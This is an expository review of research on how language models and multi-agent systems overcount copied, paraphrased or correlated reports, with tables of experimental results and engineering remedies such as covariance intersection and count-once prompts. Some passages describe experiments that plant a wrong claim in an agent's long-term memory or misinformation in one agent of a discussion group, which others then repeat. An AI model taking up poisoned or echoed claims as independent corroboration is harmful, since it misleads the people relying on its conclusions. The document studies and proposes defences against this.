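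Kawada and Kellis also found that the same evidence can improve a model that is weak at a task and harm one that is strong at it. Suppose a message is right 60% of the time, and a model adopts it in half of all cases, whether or not it is right. A model that would solve 40% of the problems alone then solves 50%, while one that would solve 90% alone solves only 75%. If repeating the message raises adoption to 80%, the weak model improves to 56%, but the strong one falls to 66%. On average, a rational reader can't lose accuracy this way, because she can always keep her own answer. The number of weights in a model did not determine how much of its earlier opinion it kept.

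The formula also implies that messages are most persuasive when they contain an answer the model was already somewhat likely to give. Kawada and Kellis give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. If a calculator reports 137 and the model was already prone to that mistake, the report reinforces it. A second model prone to the same mistake would tend to supply such reports.

Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed answers in separate trials and found that checking well often had little effect on whether the models used those answers. On problems with logical constraints, models that had correctly rejected an answer still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when it arrived as a message.

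### Recognising a shared source and using it

A similar gap exists between recognising where a report comes from and using that knowledge. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which observers record something and messengers pass the records on. They asked for factual answers about the sources and for a judgement in separate prompts, so that answering the factual questions could not remind a model what to consider in its judgement.

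In one test, two observers disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Zhang and colleagues swapped the two track records and measured how much the models' choices changed. In another test, they varied whether the current reports were based on one original record or on separate ones. The table shows the effects for six of the models, in percentage points.

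| Model | Identified the better track record | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of shared or separate records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All six models could nearly always identify the observer with the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol changed sides every time the records were swapped. Zhang and colleagues don't treat any choice as correct while the disagreement is unresolved. Still, an observer who is right half the time about two possible answers provides no information, so a reader who trusted the track records and had no other evidence would always follow the observer with the better record. By that standard, most of the models made little use of the records.

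The models differed just as much in how strongly they responded to independence, as the last column shows. A model with a low number there may still distinguish copies from separate evidence in other settings. In a simpler test, two messengers passed on either the same record or different ones. This changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points, although independence had almost no effect on it in the larger test. The larger test also varied track records and the quality of the evidence, and GPT-6 Sol may have followed the track records so closely that independence rarely made a difference.

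Qwen3.5-27B did well in the simpler test. Its choices changed by 2.0 points when a report was repeated, by 5.7 when a second messenger passed on the same report, and by 58.7 when the second messenger had a separate record. This is almost the reverse of phi4's behaviour with the newspaper reports. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues' scenarios always described how each report reached the reader.

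Zhang and colleagues also tried to get models to use facts they already had. Restating the relevant facts just before the question increased Qwen3.5-27B's response to track records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging those facts by source instead of in a paragraph did not increase it further, but a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64.4. For independence, listing the facts by source instead of in prose increased the response of two 27-billion-weight models to separate records by about 10 points. In a 9-billion-weight model, adding the rule raised the response to separate records from 36.2 to 58.2 points, while the response to track records stayed below 1 point. None of these prompts gave the models new evidence. The researchers tested only three models, all from the Qwen family, and their paper is also an unreviewed preprint.

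### Several papers from one medical trial

Many medical reports share a source without being copies. After a trial's main results appear, its researchers may publish follow-ups or analyses of particular groups of patients. These papers have different titles and new details but depend on the same patients. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models count such papers as separate studies.

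One of their cases concerns the migraine drug erenumab. The initial evidence is the main report of the STRIVE trial, and the additional paper is either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial, ARISE. In the recognition task, a model saw both additional papers and had to choose the independent one. In the judgement task, run in a separate conversation, it saw the initial evidence with one of the additional papers, assessed the claim that erenumab reduces migraines, and marked whether there was independent corroboration.

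OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the right paper in all ten recognition attempts in each of three such cases. But in the judgement task, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts in each case. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, showed the same contrast in some cases. The other two small models often changed their recognition answers when the order of the papers changed.

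The contrast may exaggerate GPT-5.5's failure. The recognition prompt explained that a follow-up or secondary analysis of the same study is not independent, but the standard judgement prompt didn't define "independent". GPT-5.5 might have taken "independent corroboration" to mean that another paper supports the claim. When the researchers added a general policy on reports from the same study, in a case about kidney disease, GPT-5.5 no longer made the error in any of its five attempts. Qwen3-4B still made it every time with the same information, so a missing definition can't fully explain that model's error.

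Krishna and colleagues also tested an instruction to group papers by trial before judging the claim. In two further cases, the instruction reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four in five attempts to none, and the model still recognised the separate trial every time. Ministral-3-8B went from five errors to none in one case and gave no valid answers in the other. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the error in every attempt with or without the instruction.

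The evidence is narrow. Krishna and colleagues tested lineage directly in only a handful of cases, and repeating each prompt five times showed how stable the answers were but added no new cases. They also measured whether a model labeled a paper correctly, but a model that mislabels a follow-up as independent may not become much more confident in the drug. Their paper, like the other three, is a preprint with no sign of peer review, whereas the experiments by Schuster and colleagues and by Naphade have appeared in conference proceedings.

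### Why some models discount copies and others don't

Across these experiments, stronger models are better at recognising exact copies. Phi4 and Llama 3.2 counted these copies as support even after reading that they came from one story. In Krishna and colleagues' original cases, GPT-5.5 treated exact repeats and unchanged evidence correctly in all 45 attempts, although it miscounted papers from one trial in the same task. In Shao and colleagues' test, two recent models gave almost exactly the right answer when they were given a full description of how the reports had arisen, including all the probabilities. But a strong model can still mishandle copies, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with three of them when it was allowed to be unsure.

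Different wording makes a shared source much harder to notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim after three differently worded reports, compared with 76% after three copies. Naphade similarly found that ten paraphrases persuaded models more often than ten separate documents. Llama 3.2, however, trusted identical reports more than reworded ones.

However, trusting differently worded reports more isn't necessarily a mistake when the prompt gives no information about their source, because Bara proved that the reports alone can't settle how much weight they deserve. Three newspapers that describe an event in their own words may well have sent three reporters, so a reader who knows nothing more has some reason to become more confident. The clearest errors are therefore those models make after being told that the reports share a source, such as phi4's 99% acceptance of three reports labelled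 as rewrites of one story.

Some models that respond to this information respond too strongly. An appropriate correction would remove the extra weight added by the copies but keep the weight of the original report. GPT-5.5 came close to this in the medical cases. When instructed to group papers by trial, it stopped crediting the follow-up without reducing the support it drew from the separate trial. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between true and false, it gave the copied reports no credit at all.

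## How groups of similar models produce false corroboration, 2025 to 2026

In the experiments on copies described so far, researchers wrote or collected the repeated reports themselves. A system of several AI agents can produce repeated reports without anyone intending it. An agent here is a language model given a task and often tools, such as a search engine. Suppose the manager gives the supplier's accounts to ten agents built on the same model and asks another model, the receiver, to combine their reports.

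All ten agents notice that the supplier's large loan falls due before its customers pay, because they read the same accounts and have the same training. Each explains this in its own words. One writes about liquidity, another about the timing of debt, and a third about slow-paying customers. The receiver sees ten reports that predict bankruptcy, apparently for several different reasons, and becomes almost certain that the supplier will go bankrupt. It saves its conclusion in the company's shared files. A week later, another agent searches the files for the supplier, finds the conclusion next to the ten reports, and counts it as an eleventh report. This is spurious corroboration, agreement that looks like independent support but comes from one source or one shared error.

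### Three sources of dependence

The agents' reports can depend on each other in three ways:

- **A common document.** If the accounts overstate the reserves, every agent that reads them carefully will overstate the reserves too.
- **A common error learned in training.** If the model tends to misclassify a certain type of loan, all ten agents may do so, even when each reads a different document.
- **One agent hearing another.** If the agents talk before they report, one agent's slip can spread to the rest.

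A log of files and messages would show whether agents had read the same document or talked to each other, but not whether they had learned the same error in training, because no agent passed it to another.

Suppose ten agents estimate the supplier's cash reserves from the same accounts, with errors measured in units of 10 million dollars. The accounts contain an error of variance 1, and each agent adds an independent reading error, also of variance 1, so a single report has an error variance of 2. Averaging the ten reports shrinks only the reading errors, so the variance of the average is 1 + 1/10 = 1.1. A receiver that assumes the reports' errors are independent divides the whole variance by ten and gets 0.2.

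A correct 95% range would extend about $21 million on either side of the average, but the receiver would report one that extends about $9 million. That narrower range would contain the true value only about 60% of the time.

The next table varies what the ten agents share. When they don't share a document, each agent reads a separate document that has its own error of variance 1.

| What the ten agents share | Actual variance of their average | Variance the receiver assumes |
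|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One document | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Half of the variance of their reading errors, from training | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| One agent's estimate, which the other nine move halfway towards | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| All three | 1.66 | 0.20 |

Using several agents still helps in every row, because one agent alone would have a variance of 2. But the receiver's confidence rises much faster than its accuracy.

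### How often different models make the same mistake

Developers might use models from different companies to avoid shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how different such models are. They took hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked at the questions both got wrong.

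| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Expected agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs that agreed more than expected | 97.5% | 100% |

Models from the same company agreed on more of their wrong answers, and so did models with the same architecture, although the researchers could compare architectures only on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for these similarities. According to the fitted equation for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. For two models one standard deviation above average accuracy, the figure was about 74%. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87%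 of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, unrelated models will choose it too. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error. This might explain part of the pattern among accurate models. All of these models have since been replaced, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

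A shared error misleads the receiver whatever its cause. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated and they picked wrong options at random, an answer they agreed on would be right 94% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, that figure falls to 90%. Models also tend to find the same questions hard. If both are also wrong on 20% of the questions, rather than the 9% expected by chance, an agreed answer is right only 83% of the time. Agreement then adds 13 points to the 70% accuracy of a single model, instead of 24.

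Kim and colleagues also had models act as judges, using each judge's own answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. A second model asked to check the first can therefore confirm a wrong answer because both made the same mistake.

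In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random rankings would have left out 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is error. But an applicant who receives twenty rejections, or an observer who counts them, learns much less from them than from twenty independent judgements.

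### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Kim and colleagues compared different models, while Bara measured what happens when one model reads the same document many times. Bara also defined the problem generally, borrowing from computer security the idea of a Sybil attack, in which one participant creates many false identities to gain influence. An "epistemic Sybil" is a report that adds no information about the truth beyond what the receiver already has. A system resists epistemic Sybils if adding such a report doesn't change its judgement.

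In the experiment, a small Claude model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier figure. The model had to work out the total. The memos differed from the true revenue by a small random amount. Because the companies were invented, the model could not know the answer from training.

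Bara then combined the estimates with a formula that treats every report as independent, and checked how often the formula's 95% range contained the true revenue. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report per company, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. With the 32 reports, the typical error was more than five times what the formula implied.

Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos, to check that the number of reports wasn't itself the cause. The range contained the true revenue 40% of the time with one memo and 93% of the time with 16, one for each report. With 16 memos, the naive formula did as well as one that accounted for lineage.

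The formula that allowed for a shared memo was much better calibrated throughout, but it was still somewhat overconfident because it wrongly assumed that the model's reading errors were independent. Bara estimated their correlation at 0.72 from a separate set of companies. Averaging 32 readings reduced the variance of the error by only 18%. It would have reduced it by about 65% if the reading errors had been independent.

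By these estimates, about 33% of the variance of the error in a single report came from the memo, 48% from reading errors that the model tended to repeat, and 19% from errors that differed between readings. Only the last part shrinks with more readings, so even an unlimited number would be worth no more than about 1.23 independent reports. In this experiment, the model's repeated errors were a larger source of dependence than the shared document. Bara decided to test for repeated errors only after the simpler formula had failed, but a formula that included them kept its coverage between 94% and 95% for any number of reports.

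The result comes from one kind of invented memo and one small model that was unreliable at arithmetic. A better model would probably make fewer reading errors, which would leave the memo as the main problem.

### Different words for the same source

A natural defence is to group reports with similar text, as Metales and colleagues did with news articles. Bara tested a simple version that compares the reports' written reasons. Each test had four reports, either all on one memo or on four separate memos. A second program replaced the reasons with prepared text, in either similar or different vocabulary, and left the estimates unchanged.

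Changing the vocabulary raised the average number of groups by 1.4. Going from one memo to four raised it by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. At a threshold chosen on separate data, the program wrongly merged 62% of pairs that came from different memos but used similar words, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs that came from the same memo but used different words. At every other threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

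The test was deliberately harsh because the prepared text contained nothing specific to any report, so the program could rely only on vocabulary. Real reports usually contain names and figures, which can be better evidence of their origin, as Metales and colleagues found with the rewritten news articles. The experiment still shows that differences in wording can completely hide a common source from a program that relies on wording.

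People can also mistake differences in wording for independence. *Do Four LLMs Think Independently?*, an informal post, describes asking four models from different companies about six claims. All four gave the same verdict on every claim, but their reasons shared few words. The post uses this overlap in wording in the formula for the effective number of reports and concludes that the four models amount to 2.83 independent witnesses. The figure is 2.55 even for the claim that water boils at 100°C at normal pressure. But the formula requires the correlation between the models' errors, which overlap in wording doesn't measure. Models can word the same textbook fact differently or give different justifications for the same mistaken belief.

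### What agents lose when they talk

Agents that discuss a question before answering could in principle depend less on any one source, because each can contribute facts the others lack. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tested whether discussion preserves these facts. They took 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news topics, and broke the background of each into short factual statements. They marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no, then exchanged messages with the others for three rounds.

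The table shows the share of critical facts that no agent still mentioned after the third round, when every agent could hear all the others.

| Model used for all agents | Moral disputes | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 | 23% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22% | 28% |

Agents leave things out when they write several messages in a row, so Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 agents continue for three rounds without seeing each other's messages. These agents lost 19% of the critical facts on news topics, compared with 68% in the discussion, so most of the loss came from the interaction. In GPT-4.1's discussions, the agents' positions became steadily more alike as the facts disappeared.

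Some compression is harmless, so the researchers tested whether the lost information mattered. They selected moral disputes that a single model judged correctly when it had the full background. After a discussion, the group judged 19% of them incorrectly. This somewhat overstates the harm, because every selected case started with a correct judgment, so random changes could only make the results worse.

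The agents' shared training may explain part of the convergence. In 59% to 76% of cases, the group's final majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. Two unrelated yes-or-no answers would match about half the time if both answers were equally common, so the connection is moderate. Still, it suggests that agents with different facts and starting positions tend to drift back towards what their shared model already favoured. A receiver that sees them agree may be counting this one tendency several times.

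A group of models from different companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5) lost 40% of the critical facts on news topics, while a group of three GPT versions lost 64%. Most of this difference may be because Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 keep more facts anyway, since the three models in the mixed group lost an average of 44% when each discussed only with copies of itself. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreement but hardly changed how many facts they kept.

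One agent can also introduce a claim that the others repeat. Wan and colleagues gave one GPT-4.1 agent a piece of misinformation about a news topic and gave the others true facts. 37% of the other agents included the misinformation in their conclusions. GPT-4.1 recognised every one of these claims as false when it had the complete article.

The facts that survived discussion were on average more general than those that disappeared. This could make false corroboration harder to detect, because specific details often reveal where a claim came from. A receiver can tell that two agents used the same page if both report that "page 12 of the March accounts lists a loan due in June", but not if both say only that the supplier has "short-term financing problems".

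### Conclusions that return from memory

Many agents save notes that they or other agents can search later. A search usually returns a limited number of entries that best match the question. If several versions of an old claim all match well, they can fill the list and keep independent evidence out of the searching agent's context, which gives the claim more weight.

*Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can become a cycle. Entries that share a source form a majority, and the system adopts their answer and stores it as another entry for the next search. This resembles the second round of the 2003 model, in which B hears opinions from other people that already include his own earlier opinion.

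Lin and colleagues added paraphrases and summaries of stored entries to existing tests of agents' memory. In some cases on one test, these related entries outnumbered the entries that supported the correct answer. A majority vote answered 34% of these cases correctly, and a model that simply read the entries answered 39% correctly. A method that estimated how many separate sources lay behind the entries reached 71%. Because the researchers created the related entries, the results show how voting fails once a false majority exists, but not how often one arises. They also don't measure how a majority grows as the system stores its own answers.

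Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, measured that growth in a single agent. They planted a wrong answer in the agent's memory for each of 190 questions. In one condition, the agent only stored the wrong answer once. In the second, it also retrieved the answer six times, and in the third, it wrote a new version back to memory after each of the six retrievals. They then added a verified correction and asked the question. They repeated this with four memory programs, and the table gives the results as ranges.

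| | Stored once | Retrieved six times | Retrieved and written back six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim's share of the search results before the correction | 39–40% | 39–40% | 93% |
| Correct answers after the correction | 98% | 98% | 64–68% |
| Answers that repeated the wrong claim | 0% | 0% | 20–23% |

The share in the first row gives more weight to higher-ranked results and closer matches with the original claim. Reading the claim again had no effect, because it left the memory unchanged. Writing the claim back to memory created six more entries with the same source. These still competed with the later correction, which had replaced neither the original entry nor the entries derived from it.

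After the correction, Li and colleagues ran 30 more searches without storing anything new. The old claim's share stayed at roughly 65% to 69%, as one would expect from a memory that nobody edits. Old copies in such a memory do not fade by themselves, whereas people gradually forget.

The experiment used planted wrong claims and required the agent to write back after every retrieval, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. It also tested only one agent. Several agents sharing one memory could add versions of a claim faster than a single agent, and each version would carry a different agent's name, but neither study measured how quickly this would happen.

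### When agreement among similar models is informative

Agreement between similar models can still be useful evidence. Separate attempts at a long calculation can support each other, as the separate solutions of the students did in the exam example. The self-consistency method uses this idea. A model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in how it writes each answer, and a program picks the most common result.

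Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. In the first case, its errors are slips, spread evenly over ten wrong answers. In the second, its errors all come from the same misreading of the question, so they give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the most common answer is correct in each case, with ties broken at random.

| Number of attempts | Wrong answers are scattered slips | Wrong answers come from one misunderstanding |
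|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 64% | 32% |
| 25 | Over 98% | 15% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 2% |

Repeated sampling helps in the middle column because the model gives the right answer more often than any other, even though most of its answers are wrong. In the last column, the model gives a wrong answer most often, and more attempts only make this clearer. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, make the general point that repeated sampling can establish which answer a model gives most often, which is a separate matter from whether that answer is true.

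Sampling can fail even at this more limited task if the attempts are not separate. To save computing time, some systems generate the beginning of a line of reasoning once and then continue it in several ways. All the continuations inherit any mistake in that beginning. As with other correlated reports, however many there are, they are worth only a limited number of independent ones. Adding more continuations shows where that beginning leads rather than what the model would usually answer. Fully separate attempts don't have this problem.

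A strong majority among a model's answers to one question is also weak evidence that it answers other questions consistently. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sampled Claude Haiku 4.5 on two sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the model's most common answer to each problem made up about 98% of the samples on average. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, the average was only about 43%. Yet on 24% of the AIME problems, the samples agreed strongly enough to pass a strict statistical test for a majority. The result was valid for each of those problems, but someone who saw only one of them could wrongly conclude that the model usually answers AIME problems consistently.

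It is hard to predict whether a model's errors will be scattered or shared. The model that read Bara's memos repeated most of its errors from one reading to the next, even though the memos required only a little arithmetic, where errors seem most likely to be independent. Comparing a model's attempts reveals some scattered errors but misses shared ones, because the attempts agree. Measuring shared errors requires questions with known answers, which Bara had, as did Kim and colleagues. A developer can use such questions to check how often a model's most common answer is wrong and whether a second model makes the same mistakes.

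## Ways to stop double counting and what they cost, 1997 to 2026

Engineers faced double counting long before language models existed. Suppose two radar stations track a ship. Station A sends its estimate of the ship's position to station B, which blends it with its own and sends back the result. If A then combines that result with its own estimate as though the two were independent, it counts its own measurements twice. In *Decentralized Data Fusion*, Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call this "data incest" and note that keeping track of the information the estimates share is generally cumbersome and sometimes impossible.

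### Combining sensors when nobody knows what they share

In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, a way to combine two estimates without knowing how their errors are related. If x₁ and x₂ are estimates of one quantity, with error variances P₁ and P₂, the combined estimate x and its variance P follow from

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x/P = ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂

where ω is a number between 0 and 1. The first line takes a weighted average of the two precisions, 1/P₁ and 1/P₂. The usual method for independent estimates would add them.

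If both estimates are the same, the first line becomes 1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₁ = 1/P₁, and the second gives x = x₁. So combining an estimate with itself leaves it unchanged, however many times it comes back.

Covariance intersection also underweights independent evidence. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have variance 1. If their errors are independent, their average has variance 0.5, but covariance intersection gives 1, as if there were only one estimate. The true variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the errors, so covariance intersection is correct when ρ is 1 and overstates the variance otherwise.

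For a single quantity, the method can't improve on the more precise estimate, because an average of two precisions never exceeds the larger one. It is more useful when several quantities are estimated at once. Suppose station A knows the ship's east-west position with variance 1 and its north-south position with variance 9, while station B has the two variances reversed. With ω at one half, the combined variance is 1.8 in each direction, or 3.6 in total. Either station alone has a total of 10, and if their errors were independent, combining them would give a total of 1.8. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that engineers choose ω to minimize a measure such as this total.

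A later version of covariance intersection, the split covariance intersection filter, loses less precision by separating out the part of each error that is known to be independent. In the first section's example, each reading of a ledger had an error variance of 10, of which 6 came from the ledger and 4 from the reader. For two readings combined, plain covariance intersection would give a variance of 10, and the split version would give the correct value, 8. Neither version helps if someone has understated the variance of the individual estimates, for example because nobody suspects that the ledger is wrong.

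### Finding copies by their mistakes

Websites and databases often contradict each other, and some copy from others without saying so. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed using the mistakes that sources share to infer which ones copy.

Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct values. Suppose two websites each give the right value for 80% of items and otherwise give one of ten wrong values at random. If they work independently, they agree on the right value 64% of the time and on the same wrong value 0.4% of the time. If one site copies half of its values from the other, these figures rise to 72% and 10.2%. Each shared correct value therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 1.125 and each shared mistake by 25.5, so one shared mistake is about as strong a sign of copying as 27 shared correct values.

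The program isn't told which values are wrong, so it has to estimate the true values, the accuracy of each source and the copying between sources together. In a 2010 patent application, *Dependency Between Sources in Truth Discovery*, the same three researchers describe a Bayesian method that accounts for both accuracy and dependence.

Detecting copies this way requires many items that the sources have in common, so the manager who hears one claim about one supplier from three colleagues can't use it. Kim and colleagues also found that language models share mistakes they haven't copied from each other. If independent websites gave the same wrong value in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, as many pairs of models do, a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by only 4.7. Mistaking shared training for copying does limited harm to a receiver, because agreement that comes from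 shared training should be discounted too.

### Two sources with three reports each

Covariance intersection guards against double counting when the dependence between reports is unmeasured, and copy detection tries to infer that dependence. Shao and colleagues studied an easier case, in which the receiver knows exactly how dependent the reports are.

They created 2,976 cases, each with a hidden state of 0 or 1 and two independent sources that issue three reports each. The reports follow the model in the first section, in which each report is right 65% of the time and only the dependence between reports varies. The correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At 0, all six reports are independent, and at 1, each source issues the same report three times.

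A program can calculate the correct probability for each of the 64 possible patterns of reports. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, a source is right 74.9% of the time and each report reverses its message 19.9% of the time. If the state is 1, the chance that all three reports from a source say 1 is

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

The first part covers the case where the source is correct and every report is faithful. The second covers the case where the source is mistaken and every report reverses its message. If the state is 0, the same calculation gives 0.135. The three reports therefore multiply the odds by 2.87, as much as 1.7 independent reports would. If both sources say 1 and the prior is even, the probability that the state is 1 is 0.892, compared with 0.976 at a correlation of 0 and 0.775 at a correlation of 1.

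The prompts included everything needed for this calculation: the prior, the accuracy of the sources, the chance of a reversal, the correlation, and the source of every report. The table shows how much weight four commercial models gave to three agreeing reports from one source when the prompt contained no advice on counting. A weight of 1 equals the weight of one independent report.

| Correlation within a source | Correct weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
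|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.12 |

Opus gave the correct probability to within 0.001 in all but two cases, and Sol in all but one. Haiku gave agreeing sources too much weight at every level of dependence. When the sources were fully dependent, so that three reports amounted to one, it counted them almost as three. Luna gave agreeing sources too little weight, repeating the prior in more than half of its answers.

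Shao and colleagues let Opus and Sol reason before answering but turned that feature off for Haiku and Luna, so the gap doesn't only reflect the models' general ability. Haiku still wrote some working in its visible answers. When the prompt in a later test forbade this, Haiku came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 75 of 998 cases, down from 375.

In a separate set of cases, the researchers replaced one report with a copy or paraphrase of an earlier one, labelled as such. Opus and Sol gave copies and paraphrases the same weight to almost three decimal places, and updated by the right amount when the report was new.

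These results show that some models can do the arithmetic for dependent reports, but recognising dependence in ordinary text is a different skill. When Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers that describe dependence with one of four verbal levels, Opus came within 0.001 of the earlier answer in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Some loss was unavoidable, because words can't determine a probability to three decimals. But even the verbal version stated how dependent the reports were, whereas a system that reads news articles would have to work that out.

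### What the count-once instruction did

The researchers then added a count-once rule to the same prompts. For each source, the model was to "use only its earliest original report and count it once" and ignore the other two. The model could still see all six reports.

The error here is the squared difference between a model's probability and the correct one. The table shows how much the instruction reduced this error, so a negative number means the instruction made the answers worse.

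| Correlation within a source | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0440 | −0.0441 | −0.0295 | +0.0140 |
| 0.3 | −0.0228 | −0.0230 | −0.0066 | +0.0022 |
| 0.6 | −0.0123 | −0.0123 | +0.0095 | +0.0047 |
| 1 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | +0.0302 | +0.0030 |

An average squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Opus and Sol had been almost perfect before the instruction, which made them discard four of six independent reports at zero dependence. Haiku lost accuracy when the reports were independent and gained about as much when they were copies. Luna's gain is statistically significant only in the first row.

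The instruction also helped two older open-weight models most at full dependence, which were tested with a slightly different prompt. Without it, Qwen2.5-32B counted three copies as about 3.4 independent reports and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. The instruction reduced Qwen's error by 0.078 and Gemma's by 0.043. At zero dependence, it increased Gemma's error by about 0.026.

### Why obeying the rule and gaining from it come apart

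A model that follows the instructed rule exactly replaces its own error with the rule's, so its gain is its old error minus the rule's error. On these cases, the rule's error was 0.0441 at zero dependence and fell to 0.0230, 0.0123 and then 0 as dependence rose. Opus and Sol had almost no error before the instruction and followed the rule in every case, so they ended up with the rule's error.

Haiku followed the rule about equally often at zero dependence (727 of 744 cases) and at full dependence (729). As the reports became more dependent, Haiku's own error rose from 0.0139 to 0.0312 because it kept giving them too much weight, while the rule's error fell to zero.

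Luna improved at zero dependence while hardly following the rule. Its answer matched the rule's in 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of these the rule's answer was just the prior, which Luna tended to give anyway. If q is a model's answer, f the rule's answer and b the correct one, then

(q − b)² = (f − b)² + (q − f)² + 2(q − f)(f − b)

The first term on the right is the rule's error, and the second is the model's departure from the rule. The third is negative when the model departs from the rule in the direction of the correct answer. Luna's averages for the three terms were 0.0441, 0.0341 and −0.0134, which add up to an error of 0.0648, compared with 0.0789 without the instruction.

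A developer who checked only whether the models obeyed would rank Opus and Sol first and Luna last, the exact reverse of their order by benefit at zero dependence. Shao and colleagues registered the study's main tests in advance but treat these comparisons between individual models as descriptive.

They recommend testing any such instruction on questions with known answers, with and without it. The developer scores each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Unpredictability in the outcomes adds the same amount, on average, to both versions' scores, so the difference between the scores estimates how much the instruction helps, even if nobody knows how dependent the reports are. Running the whole experiment on all four commercial models cost about $100.

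A gentler instruction did much less harm. It reminded the models that copies add nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that they should count neither too much nor too little. The largest loss it caused in any of the four models was 0.0002. It also did little for Haiku, the model that most needed correction, reducing its error at full dependence by only 0.0027. Arranging the reports under source headings had small and inconsistent effects.

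### What other remedies need to know

Other remedies change what the receiver sees, how it is trained, or how a program combines the answers. Each needs different information and fails in a different way.

| Remedy | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removing near-duplicates | Measurable similarity between texts | It misses rewritten copies and can delete independent reports that use standard wording |
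| Tracking lineage | A record of where each report came from | The record may be incomplete or false, and it doesn't cover errors learned in training |
| Training a model to use lineage | Lineage records and many training cases with correct answers | The skill may not carry over to other kinds of text |
| Merging records by source | The correct grouping of records | Wrong groups add or remove weight |
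| Adjusting votes for correlation | Past questions on which the voters' errors are known | New questions may produce different shared errors |
| Comparing the agents' reasoning | Written reasoning and a competent judge | If all the agents make the same mistake, there is nothing to compare |

Removing near-duplicates protected the small judges from copied news stories, but not from sources that coordinated a lie and wrote it up separately. Bara showed that wording can hide a common source completely. Removing duplicates can also discard independent evidence, as Shao and colleagues calculated for a program that deleted every repeated sentence and counted what was left. When all six reports were independent but used the same sentence, the program kept at most one report for each answer, which produced an error of 0.0685. When every report used a different sentence, the evidence was equally strong,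 but the program deleted nothing and made no error.

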